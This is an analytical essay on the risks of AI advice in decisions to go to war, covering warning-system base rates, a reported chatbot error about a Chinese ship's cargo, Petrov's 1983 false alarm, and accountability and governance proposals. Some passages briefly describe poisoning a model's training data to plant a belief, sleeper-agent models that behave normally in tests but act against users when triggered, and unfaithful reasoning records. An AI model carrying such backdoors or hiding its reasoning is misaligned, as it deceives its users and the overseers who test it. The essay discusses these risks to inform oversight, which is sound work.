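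The system flags 90% of real preparations for an attack. A leader who hears that it is "90% accurate" may think that a flag means an attack is 90% likely, but to judge that, the leader needs to know what share of flags are real. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events. This system would classify about 95% of all cases correctly, while software that never raised an alarm would be right in 99% of cases and miss every attack.

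Now suppose the leader hears about two flags. If the second comes from an equally good system whose mistakes are independent of the first's, it would flag 90% of the 360 real cases and 5% of the 1,980 false alarms. That leaves 324 real cases and 99 false ones, so an attack is about 77% likely. But if both flags come from the same model and the same data, the second appears whenever the first does, so the chance is still 15%.

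Many cases would fall in between, such as two different models that analyse the same satellite images. Suppose the second model repeated 95% of the first one's correct warnings and half of its false alarms. If both models warned of an attack, the chance of one would then be about 26%.

| What the leader has | Calculation | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 360 / (360 + 1,980) | 15% |
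| Two independent flags | 324 / (324 + 99) | 77% |
| Two flags from the same model and data | 360 / (360 + 1,980) | 15% |
| Two flags from different models with the same images | 342 / (342 + 990) | 26% |

Developers could help prevent the "90% accurate" mistake by stating the false-alarm rate next to the detection rate. They could not work out the 15%, because it also depends on how often this neighbour moves troops without attacking. Integrators are better placed to combine the figures and display the result. They could also catch the double counting, since they know which model and data produced each flag. Users can't do these calculations without the figures, but even a leader without technical knowledge can ask how many earlier warnings turned out to be true and whether two warnings share a source.

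The least reliable number in the example is the 1% of troop movements that are real preparations for an attack, because nobody can measure that share for a real adversary. One flag would make an attack 49% likely if the share were 5%, but less than 2% likely if it were 0.1%. A regional expert who can narrow that range may improve the estimate more than better software would.

Even at 15%, the flag is useful because it raises the estimated probability of an attack to about 15 times what it was before. That is a good reason to take more satellite images or telephone the neighbour's defence minister, but not to strike first, since in 85% of such cases the neighbour was not preparing to attack.

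### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 Lillis and Cohen reported on CNN that an AI error had almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship. That spring, during the war with Iran, a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intelligence from intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

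The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made the report look like conventional intelligence, as Schuler recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). Commanders treated it as accurate. Armed troops prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

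Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN's story relies on four unnamed sources, all of whom described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said armed troops were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said planes were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

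Some of these caveats disappeared as other outlets retold the story. Slashdot's headline, *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), presented one source's opinion as fact. *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'* (Greenbaum, 2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what the cargo was, but added that it "certainly" could not have become a nuclear bomb.

The analyst's second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Readers can easily recognise a chatbot's answer on a screen, and might have asked where it came from. Once the answer was in the standard format, commanders could reasonably assume that a trained person had weighed the evidence. If a line at the top had stated that AI identified the cargo, they would have known what to check. Integrators could have built this label into the reporting software.

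It is unclear whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components or misread its sources. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, meaning an invention, but the passages of CNN's story that Slashdot reprinted describe only an inaccurate identification. If the model invented the cargo, the developer needs to fix the model, but a cargo specialist might have caught the mistake if the manifest listed an ambiguous item, such as a pump with both civilian and nuclear uses. The chatbot could draw on secret intercepts, so it was probably an approved system, and a ban on public chatbots would not have prevented the error.

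No single rule determined who should have checked the answer. Military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and they have no common standard for verifying the systems' output. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before. Outsiders don't know how many there were or how often officials caught them early, so they cannot tell whether the ship incident was a rare accident or the most dramatic of many.

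"Almost started a war" may be too strong, because Washington and Beijing would both have had to make further decisions before a boarding led to war. But boarding the ship by force would have been a serious step against a country the United States was at peace with. Schuler and The Maritime Executive describe commanders and other officials acting on the report, and neither mentions a decision by the president. A government could therefore start a conflict through a series of military decisions without its leader facing a clear choice about going to war.

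### Petrov's doubt in 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon the system was reporting five. Stanislav Petrov, an engineer and lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer. Soviet procedure called for a nuclear counter-attack. Petrov judged that the alarm was false, and no missiles arrived. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

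Petrov described his decision as 50/50 in an interview with the Associated Press, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He said there was no time to think about starting a world war: "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was." According to the interview, he reported the malfunction to a commander, but according to BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he decided not to report the apparent launches to superiors at all. In both accounts, he refused to report them as a real attack.

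Petrov could doubt the alarm because he knew that a machine had raised it and that the satellite system was new. He also expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. Ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch. Radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence at first, but it came from a separate system.

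The extra missiles might have convinced a less careful officer. The same satellite system reported all five launches, so a single fault could explain them all. Treating five launches as much stronger evidence than one would be the same mistake as treating two flags from one model as independent.

The commanders in the ship case had less reason to doubt what they read, because the report looked normal and they did not know it came from a chatbot. The analyst was in a position more like Petrov's but passed the answer on. Petrov told the BBC that if he had sent the warning up the chain of command, "nobody would have said a word against it". In both cases, passing the information on was safe for the person at the bottom of the chain.

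Petrov's story is famous because he was right, and an officer who dismissed a real attack would be remembered very differently. His story therefore does not mean that people should generally distrust warning systems. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Petrov could do so because he could check a second system and had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like. The officials who stopped the boarding could check the underlying intelligence, but did so only once planes were in the air.

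### Assaad and Williams on complexity

Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, treat errors like these as a problem of the whole socio-technical system. They worry about effects on the people around the decision that are subtler and harder to trace than a leader declaring war because a machine recommended it, which they do not expect. They know of no government that uses such systems directly in decisions to resort to force, so they base their analysis on an imaginary one.

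In this system, one set of models searches sensor data for changes from peacetime, such as weapons fire or unusual traffic on strategic routes. Another set looks for anomalies in intelligence, news reports and transcripts. Both contribute to a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to other models that suggest how to use force. A mistake in the analysis could therefore reach the leader twice, as a warning and as a plan based on that warning.

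Assaad and Williams call one source of trouble *interactive and nonlinear complexity*. The more parts a system has, the more ways they can affect each other. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. An error in one part can cause errors in others, and the final effect may be hard to trace to its cause. In their example, the model that tracks the adversary's forces was trained on civilian data collected in peacetime. Shortly before a war, those forces may behave in ways the data never included, so the system could misjudge where they are and recommend an unnecessary and ineffective attack.

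The people who label training data can add to this problem. Technology companies outsource much of this work to countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, and a labeller there may know little about a distant border dispute. This matters most in the "grey zone", where states pressure each other without open war. A labeller may correctly label a vessel near a disputed island as a fishing boat without realising that a government sent it there to assert a claim.

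*Software complexity* comes from the models themselves, whose answers people often cannot predict or explain. Assaad and Williams describe this as a loss of knowledge, which can lead users to trust a system completely or not at all. The usual remedy is to train people in realistic situations until they know when the system is reliable. Assaad and Williams doubt that such training is possible for a decision to go to war.

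They also argue that a system's unpredictability stays within the limits of its purpose and capabilities. That is reassuring for software that can only count vehicles, but much less so for a general chatbot, which in the ship case could both misidentify the cargo and write the official report about it.

Their third category, *dynamic complexity*, concerns speed and scale. AI changes and spreads faster than safety rules can follow. Data also reach a system with different delays. A satellite image might be ten minutes old, an intercepted call a day old and an embassy's assessment a week old. Even if every item is correct, the system may combine them into a picture that was never true. If the neighbour's troops went home this morning, yesterday's call could still make an attack look likely.

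Assaad and Williams do not measure these kinds of complexity or show how often each causes harm, and the categories overlap. The ship case also suggests that an error can travel far through a simple process, since that one involved only an analyst, a chatbot and a standard report. Assaad and Williams's framework fits large platforms better, where so many models and data feeds contribute to each result that investigators may struggle to find the one that failed.

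### Whether leaders mistook speed for victory

A system can also mislead leaders while working well. Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war with Iran had surprised them. The headline of O'Connor's article, which describes the war as "betrayed by AI", goes further than the text, in which former officials say that the systems largely performed as programmed.

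Applying Feldstein's claim to the decision to start the war would require evidence that leaders already expected rapid strikes to bring victory when they ordered the attack, and that AI had helped create this expectation.

There is good evidence that the strikes did not succeed. US forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first weeks, and the administration repeatedly declared victory. But in June Turse (2026) concluded in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of the war's stated goals. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. It is less certain whether leaders believed the strikes had succeeded, because governments have political reasons to declare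 victory even when they doubt it.

The evidence that AI caused such a belief is much weaker. In March Cooper said that AI tools helped leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". That statement praises speed but doesn't claim that speed would win the war. The US military valued speed long before it had these tools. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the Air Force has for years used the "speed of thought" as a benchmark for decisions.

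Misplaced faith in bombing predates AI. O'Connor compares Cooper's exhausted target list to remarks by Curtis LeMay, an Air Force general, about Korea and by Donald Rumsfeld, as defense secretary, about Afghanistan. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, describes the Iran campaign as another failure of strategic air power, this time with help from AI. If leaders could overestimate bombing without AI in earlier wars, the use of AI in this war does not establish that it caused the mistake.

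AI may still have worsened leaders' old mistake of focusing on what they can count, as American officials did with enemy deaths in Vietnam. Software such as Maven can give commanders a new count of targets every day, but no comparable number measures whether the enemy is closer to accepting their terms. Developers and integrators can each do their job well, building software that finds targets and making it faster, while everyone assumes that someone else is asking whether the strikes are working. Lewis made a related point to O'Connor, that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them.

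Faster targeting could also have the opposite effect. By July the Americans had nearly run out of targets and the war was not over. In a slower campaign, reaching that point might have taken much longer, and leaders could have kept believing that the next thousand strikes would be decisive.

No public evidence shows that confidence in fast targeting influenced Trump's decision to attack. Feldstein offers an expert's interpretation and cites no prewar briefing or forecast. Trump had other possible reasons to expect a quick victory, including the recent capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The assessments that Trump received before 28 February would be the most useful evidence. Feldstein's explanation would also apply to the decision to start the war if those assessments contained a prediction that Iran would give in because US forces could hit 1,000 targets a day. If the prediction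 in them rested on Iran's weakness or the success in Venezuela, his explanation would apply mainly to how leaders judged the war once it had begun.

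## Rules, training and accountability meant to close the gaps

Governments have written rules for weapons that use AI, but hardly any for AI used to give advice. United States policy may require a special review before the military can use a missile that selects its own targets, but it doesn't cover a language model used to warn a president of a coming attack.

### What existing rules cover

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was last revised in 2023. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think this software has had little scrutiny because it leaves the final decision to a person. They consider that a mistake, since the software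 has already shaped the choices by the time the person sees them.

Their memo is mostly about targeting, but the directive leaves the same gap in decisions to go to war. Simply extending the directive to those decisions would change little, because it requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that phrase still lacks a clear definition. A head of government who reads a two-line summary and then orders a strike has exercised human judgement by almost any definition. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement even on what an autonomous weapon is.

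The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models in general. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime.

International agreements also concentrate on combat. Two of the best known are the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit. Müller and colleagues found that neither distinguishes deciding to go to war from fighting one, and that both seem intended to cover the fighting. Both also describe desired results without explaining how the people who build, install or use a system should achieve them.

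A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions may help a little. It requires its parties to check whether a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", would break international law. Müller and colleagues think this duty arguably extends to software that advises on going to war, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to review decision-support systems on a similar basis. The United States never ratified the 1977 treaty. Such a review would be difficult anywhere, because a language model's output depends on questions that nobody has asked yet, whereas a lawyer can assess a new shell by finding out what it does when it explodes.

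The United Nations Charter also requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council. Müller and colleagues consider it unclear whether AI involvement changes that duty. In the border example, the government could report evidence of an imminent attack without mentioning that a model had supplied the key phrase.

### What Congress was considering in late 2026

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for military AI as part of its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, which senior Democrats had largely drafted and the Republican majority accepted. The rules would require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect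 data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Most of these requirements suit weapons better than briefings. A head of government needs no manual control to ignore a summary, but may have no reason to ignore it. Collecting near misses could be more useful than the other requirements if it included cases like the chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship. Other commands could then learn how an analyst's mistake ended up in a standard intelligence report.

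The committee also wanted to ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This ban bears most directly on the resort to force. It would clearly prevent software from ordering a launch, but it might still allow AI advice, such as a warning to a president that enemy missiles were on their way. The committee left out a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

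None of this was law in early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the version of the bill prepared for introduction in the House, is dated 8 December, and a committee's wording can be changed or dropped before a final vote. Outside groups were still lobbying over the bill that autumn. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, for example, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards.

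The Pentagon was meanwhile reorganising around autonomous weapons. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Judging by its name, the command will deal with machines that fight, so it would not change how AI is used to advise leaders.

### Who answers for a mistaken war

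Suppose the head of government in the border example orders the strike, and captured documents later show that the neighbour had planned only an exercise. The head of government says the intelligence services expected an attack. The analyst used an approved system and copied its wording. The integrators set the warning threshold that the ministry had asked for. The developer tested the model, but nobody had told the developer about this border. All of this could be true, and an inquiry might find no single mistake serious enough to explain the war.

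Mitja Sienknecht, one of the three researchers behind the work on integrators, also addresses the related problem of a responsibility gap, which arises when a machine makes a decision and no human is clearly responsible for it. Sienknecht argues that people have to take on responsibility indirectly, because a machine can cause harm but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. Sienknecht calls this "proxy responsibility" and wants governments to create an AI oversight body to make it possible. The proposal appears in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy briefs from an Australian National University project that Erskine compiled.

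The body would advise everyone involved in a decision to resort to force. It would sit inside the military organisation, with strong links to politics, law and business. Its members would include developers, integrators, decision-makers, people from civil society, and experts in law, ethics and technology. Sienknecht also sees it as a form of democratic oversight.

Erskine's brief starts from the view that political and military leaders already bear responsibility for the decision to resort to force, along with the executive and legislative bodies that take part in it. Erskine writes that advice from software "neither redirects nor dilutes" this responsibility, and wants governments to state this explicitly. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position on the conduct of war in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which insists that people must make the legal judgements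 about an attack and cannot transfer responsibility for them to a computer program.

Erskine has the stronger case where AI only advises. If an underwater drone opened fire by itself, it might be unclear who had decided to use force. In the border example, the head of government made that decision, but this does not settle who should answer for the advice. With the more sensitive of the two warning settings described earlier, a system would raise about 11 false alarms for every real one. A prime minister who never heard that figure can still be fully responsible for a strike. Whoever kept it out of the briefing should answer for doing so, but this does not reduce the prime minister's responsibility.

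An oversight body could be useful if it were accountable for the quality of the advice, for example by approving the warning threshold and checking that briefings mention it. It could also make matters worse by giving the leader someone else to blame. The proposed body would only advise, and it is hard to hold people responsible for a system they had no power to stop. The developers among its members might be judging their own product.

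International law partly avoids the problem by holding the state responsible, whichever official made the mistake. In another of the briefs, Ashley Deeks, a law professor, argues that an AI error in the resort to force would probably put the state in breach of international law. The main exception would be a mistake that was honest and objectively reasonable. That exception could give governments a reason to test their systems, since it would be hard to call a mistake reasonable if nobody had measured how often the model was wrong. But Deeks describes the law as undeveloped, and an international court usually cannot judge a state without its consent.

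Prosecuting individuals would be harder. The ICRC warns that decision-support systems may make it difficult to enforce criminal responsibility for unlawful attacks during a war. The closest equivalent for starting a war is the crime of aggression, which applies only to people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action. This requirement would exclude nearly all developers and integrators.

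### The ten pillars and a commercial language model

Müller and colleagues had proposed ten sets of questions for developers, which they called pillars. To prevent such mistakes, they extended the pillars to integrators and users. The pillars came from a guide for mathematicians. The first two cover the system's purpose and the people around it. The next three cover data, output and how the system interprets its task. Three more cover documentation, explanations and whether anyone could tell that the system was wrong. The last two cover politics and emergencies.

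The first pillar is especially important here because it concerns whether to use AI at all, while the other nine concern how to use it well. Müller and colleagues suggest that this is roughly the difference between using AI to decide whether to go to war and using it to fight one.

Their example is a government that uses an ordinary commercial language model to translate, summarise, analyse and make recommendations. The ministry in the border example could have done the same. Its integrators would first point out that nobody designed the model for decisions about war, and that relying on it could transfer power from an elected government to a private company. They would also consider who built the model and who will use it. A model may misinterpret the neighbour's newspapers if it knows little about that country's language and politics. Users may not realise that a long conversation can weaken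 a model's safeguards.

Integrators can seldom see a commercial model's training data, which an adversary may have tampered with. Müller and colleagues imagine someone creating millions of web pages that contain the line "never attack country X", so that models absorb it. The data can also be misleading even if no one has tampered with it, if it contains too much about successful wars. Fine-tuning makes only small adjustments, so integrators would have to add human checks for the biases that remain.

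Users would need to know that the model may give a wrong answer instead of indicating that it has none. They may also need a list of situations in which they should not rely on it, such as a nuclear crisis. Integrators would have to consider other governments' models too. If two opposing governments both use language models, acting on the advice could lead them to provoke each other faster than people normally would. Müller and colleagues suggest finding out whether opponents use such models, with spies if necessary, and limiting how fast one's own side acts on the advice. Over time, models may also get worse because they are trained on decisions that earlier models influenced.

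A model may also favour the interests of the country or company that built it, so the ministry might have to reject a reliable one from a rival state. It can fail when something unusual happens. One trigger Müller and colleagues mention is an odd or novel exercise by a neighbouring country, which is very close to the border example. They want integrators to have one central way to shut the model down, and to require several independent human checks before an attack based on its advice. The weapons should have a way to abort at the last minute. If the attack still goes ahead by mistake, the government should already have a channel for calming the crisis and a policy on compensation.

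Much of this is beyond an integrator's authority, since a technical team cannot direct spies or promise compensation. The pillars also lack criteria for passing. Under one of them, users consider whether they are working in an area where they could find out that an output was wrong. They usually could not if the output is a judgement about an adversary's intentions, and it is unclear whether that should end the project or only lead to more checks.

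The independent human checks also involve a difficult choice about how many officials must agree. Suppose three officials each examine a warning separately and approve 90% of real warnings and 20% of false ones. If all three must agree, they approve only 0.8% of false warnings (0.2³) but also block 27% of real ones (1 − 0.9³). If two of the three are enough, they approve about 10% of false warnings and 97% of real ones. Both rules work much less well if all three officials read the same AI summary.

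### Where each group is weakest

Müller and colleagues also rated the three groups on every pillar. At the lowest of the three grades, people generally lack awareness and can handle only very simple problems. An earlier preprint of the article gave that grade as follows.

| Pillars | Developers | Integrators | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose; perspectives | Lowest grade on both | Higher | Higher |
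| Data; output; interpreting the task | Higher | Higher | Lowest grade on all three |
| Documentation; detecting errors; explanations | Lowest grade on detecting errors | Higher | Higher |
| Politics; emergencies | Lowest grade on both | Lowest grade on emergencies | Higher |

Developers and users never have the lowest grade on the same pillar, so in principle each could supply what the other lacks. A developer could explain to a minister what a confidence score means, and the minister could explain why a firm recommendation might limit the government's options. Integrators would have to arrange that conversation. But in an emergency, developers and integrators both have the lowest grade, and the users who would have to take over may not understand the outputs they have been receiving from the model.

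Müller and colleagues based the ratings on their own experience, not on measurement. That experience was with mathematicians and AI experts, so the ratings for developers are better supported than those for heads of government. Some of the grades for users look generous. For example, users get better than the lowest grade on detecting errors, although the researchers argue that nobody can really know whether a decision to start a war was wrong. The grades can suggest what to teach each group, but a ministry should test its own staff before relying on them.

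### Proposals for particular gaps

Hoffman and Kim, quoted by Müller and colleagues, want senior decision-makers to take part in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. A defence minister who had seen a model misclassify an exercise as an attack would probably examine its next warning more carefully. Ministers would have to make time for this, and each new minister would have to repeat the process.

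Neil Renic suggests using virtual reality exercises to find the point at which decision-makers under time pressure stop thinking about ethics or stop overruling the software. Integrators could then leave a safety margin before that point. Such exercises would be easier to run with advisers than with a head of government.

To keep staff from using a system for the wrong task, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their forces may use a decision-support system. Operators would need thorough training, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam. Units would renew their certification regularly, and a designated officer would record mistakes and pass on new information. A ministry might let analysts use a model to count vehicles and translate messages but not to judge intentions.

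CSET wrote these recommendations for operations during a war. Its proposals on scope also apply well before a war, because they don't depend on past cases. Certification is harder to apply then, because an examiner can check whether an analyst knows a model's limits but has few real crises for testing whether the analyst and the model reach good judgements together.

In a brief, Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear weapons, recommends limiting the use of AI-assisted warning data and giving priority to tasks such as working out how to evade an attack. On this principle, a warning in the border example could lead the air force to move its planes out of reach, but could not by itself justify a strike. This seems one of the most practical proposals, because a false alarm would then cause some disruption and wasted fuel instead of starting a war. The neighbour might still see the planes moving and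 become alarmed.

Decision-support software has no Pentagon policy of its own, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to cover it. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI recommended a target or lethal force. Operators would have to review each target, and the system would have to keep readable records of its reasoning. In a decision to go to war, the leader is already the named person. It might help more to name the official who vouches for each AI-assisted assessment, because that official would then have a reason to read the original reports.

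Because a model's stated reasons can be unreliable, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to buy only systems whose records of reasoning faithfully reflect how they reach their outputs. They also warn of "sleeper agents", models that someone has altered to behave normally in tests but act against their users when a trigger appears. Standard safety tests may miss these alterations.

Deeks recommends contracts that give defence ministries a clear view of a model's data, training and limits, which could supply the information that integrators usually lack. Sarah Logan, another contributor to the Australian project, is less hopeful because the companies that dominate the collection of training data have little commercial reason to cooperate with intelligence agencies. A large customer could probably insist on such terms, but a small country buying an off-the-shelf model may have to accept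 whatever documentation comes with it.

**Advice that nobody independent has checked.** Assaad and Williams suggest an independent regulator, perhaps modelled on those for nuclear power and other dangerous technologies. It would ensure that experts assess the risks of each system and that governments act on the results. A regulator could examine the whole chain from the model to the briefing, whereas a developer's own tests cover only the model. It would need access to secret material and the power to stop a system. Yee-Kuang Heng proposes a team of analysts to question AI-assisted intelligence, starting well before any crisis. This team would be easier to set up than a regulator and have better access, but it would be less independent because it would work for the same government.

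### Process or prohibition

Good procedures can also make a bad use of AI look acceptable. In 2025 Overton called the British Ministry of Defence's directive on AI "a doctrine of process, not prohibition" and objected that it treats civilian deaths as something to trade off. Müller and colleagues report this criticism but still consider the directive a promising early step. The same objection applies to their own pillars. A ministry could answer every question, file the answers and tell parliament that it had used AI responsibly, even if it should not have used AI for that decision at all.

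The first pillar is meant to prevent this by allowing the answer "no". But the people answering the question were hired by the ministry to install a system, and they may lose the work if they advise against it. The objection would be weaker if someone with no stake in the project answered instead.

A ban is easiest to write for machines that act alone. Sienknecht wants an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, and Jenny Davis wants governments to prohibit the automation of decisions to resort to force. It is much harder to write a ban on AI that advises people. A rule against any use of AI before a war would cover the software that searches satellite images, and a government without that software might miss a real attack. A narrower rule could prohibit using models to judge intentions or recommend force. But staff would have to decide whether a phrase such as "consistent with preparations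 for an attack" is a summary of the evidence or a judgement about intentions, and it is some of both. Any narrow ban would therefore need training and records to work, which would bring back some of the process that its supporters distrust.

### Powerful users and short deadlines

Integrators often rank too low to resist a minister or general, so Müller and colleagues recommend treating integration as a safety-critical job, with better contracts, compulsory training and regular discussions with users. These measures would help integrators make a busy general aware of their concerns, but would do little if the general disagreed.

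Safeguards that Congress writes into law would be harder to ignore, because the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them. The board could presumably waive the changes to Directive 3000.09 that Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, because the directive is only Pentagon policy. It could not waive the Senate committee's rules if they became law. A president could still break those rules, but would risk a confrontation with Congress or the courts.

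Time is the other problem. The full version of the pillars has about 25 further questions for each pillar, or about 250 in all, and the Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their release. A team that started on the first day would have to answer eight or nine questions a day, not counting time for tests. The Senate text would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office more work just as the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two thirds. Without money and staff, even legally required testing could be reduced to signing a form.

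Osonde Osoba supports such governance programmes but describes a hypothetical scenario in which procedures slow a state's decisions and weaken deterrence, because an enemy thinks it can attack before the state responds. This is a good argument against long checks during an attack, but a weak one against testing a model months earlier, which would not delay decisions in a crisis. It also matters less when a state is considering a first strike, because the state can often keep its ability to retaliate while it checks the warning. The ICRC notes that haste also matters in decisions to resort to force, since the way people respond to a machine's analysis can determine whether they avoid a conflict or escalate it.

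### What governments and researchers have tried

Nobody has publicly tested any of these proposals on a real decision to go to war, but for several of them there is experience from a related setting.

| Proposal | Closest experience so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pillars | Industry, research and teaching | Müller and colleagues call them "tried and tested" but give no results |
| Teaching officers about AI | The West Point experiment | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but the cause is uncertain |
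| Explaining a system's output | The Israeli targeting experiment | Participants evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully, though they also accepted them more readily |
| Boards that oversee AI | Australian intelligence agencies | Many agencies have organised boards, with no reported effect on decisions |
| Recording AI incidents | Accident reporting in the US armed services | Well established for accidents, but still a proposal for AI |
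| Reviews after an AI error | The inquiry into the strike on an Iranian girls' school | Still unpublished in late November 2026 |

The Australian boards are the closest to a working reform. Logan cites a report by the country's intelligence watchdog, which found that many agencies were setting them up and paying attention to ethics and bias. Logan wants the boards to discuss accuracy as well. An agency could treat every group fairly and use its data lawfully but still be wrong about whether a neighbouring state was about to attack.

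The Australian project had funding from the country's defence department, and its researchers discussed the draft briefs with civil servants from several departments in July 2024. Erskine later sent a shorter version to the UN Secretary-General in connection with a General Assembly resolution on military AI. Neither version reports that a government has adopted the recommendations.
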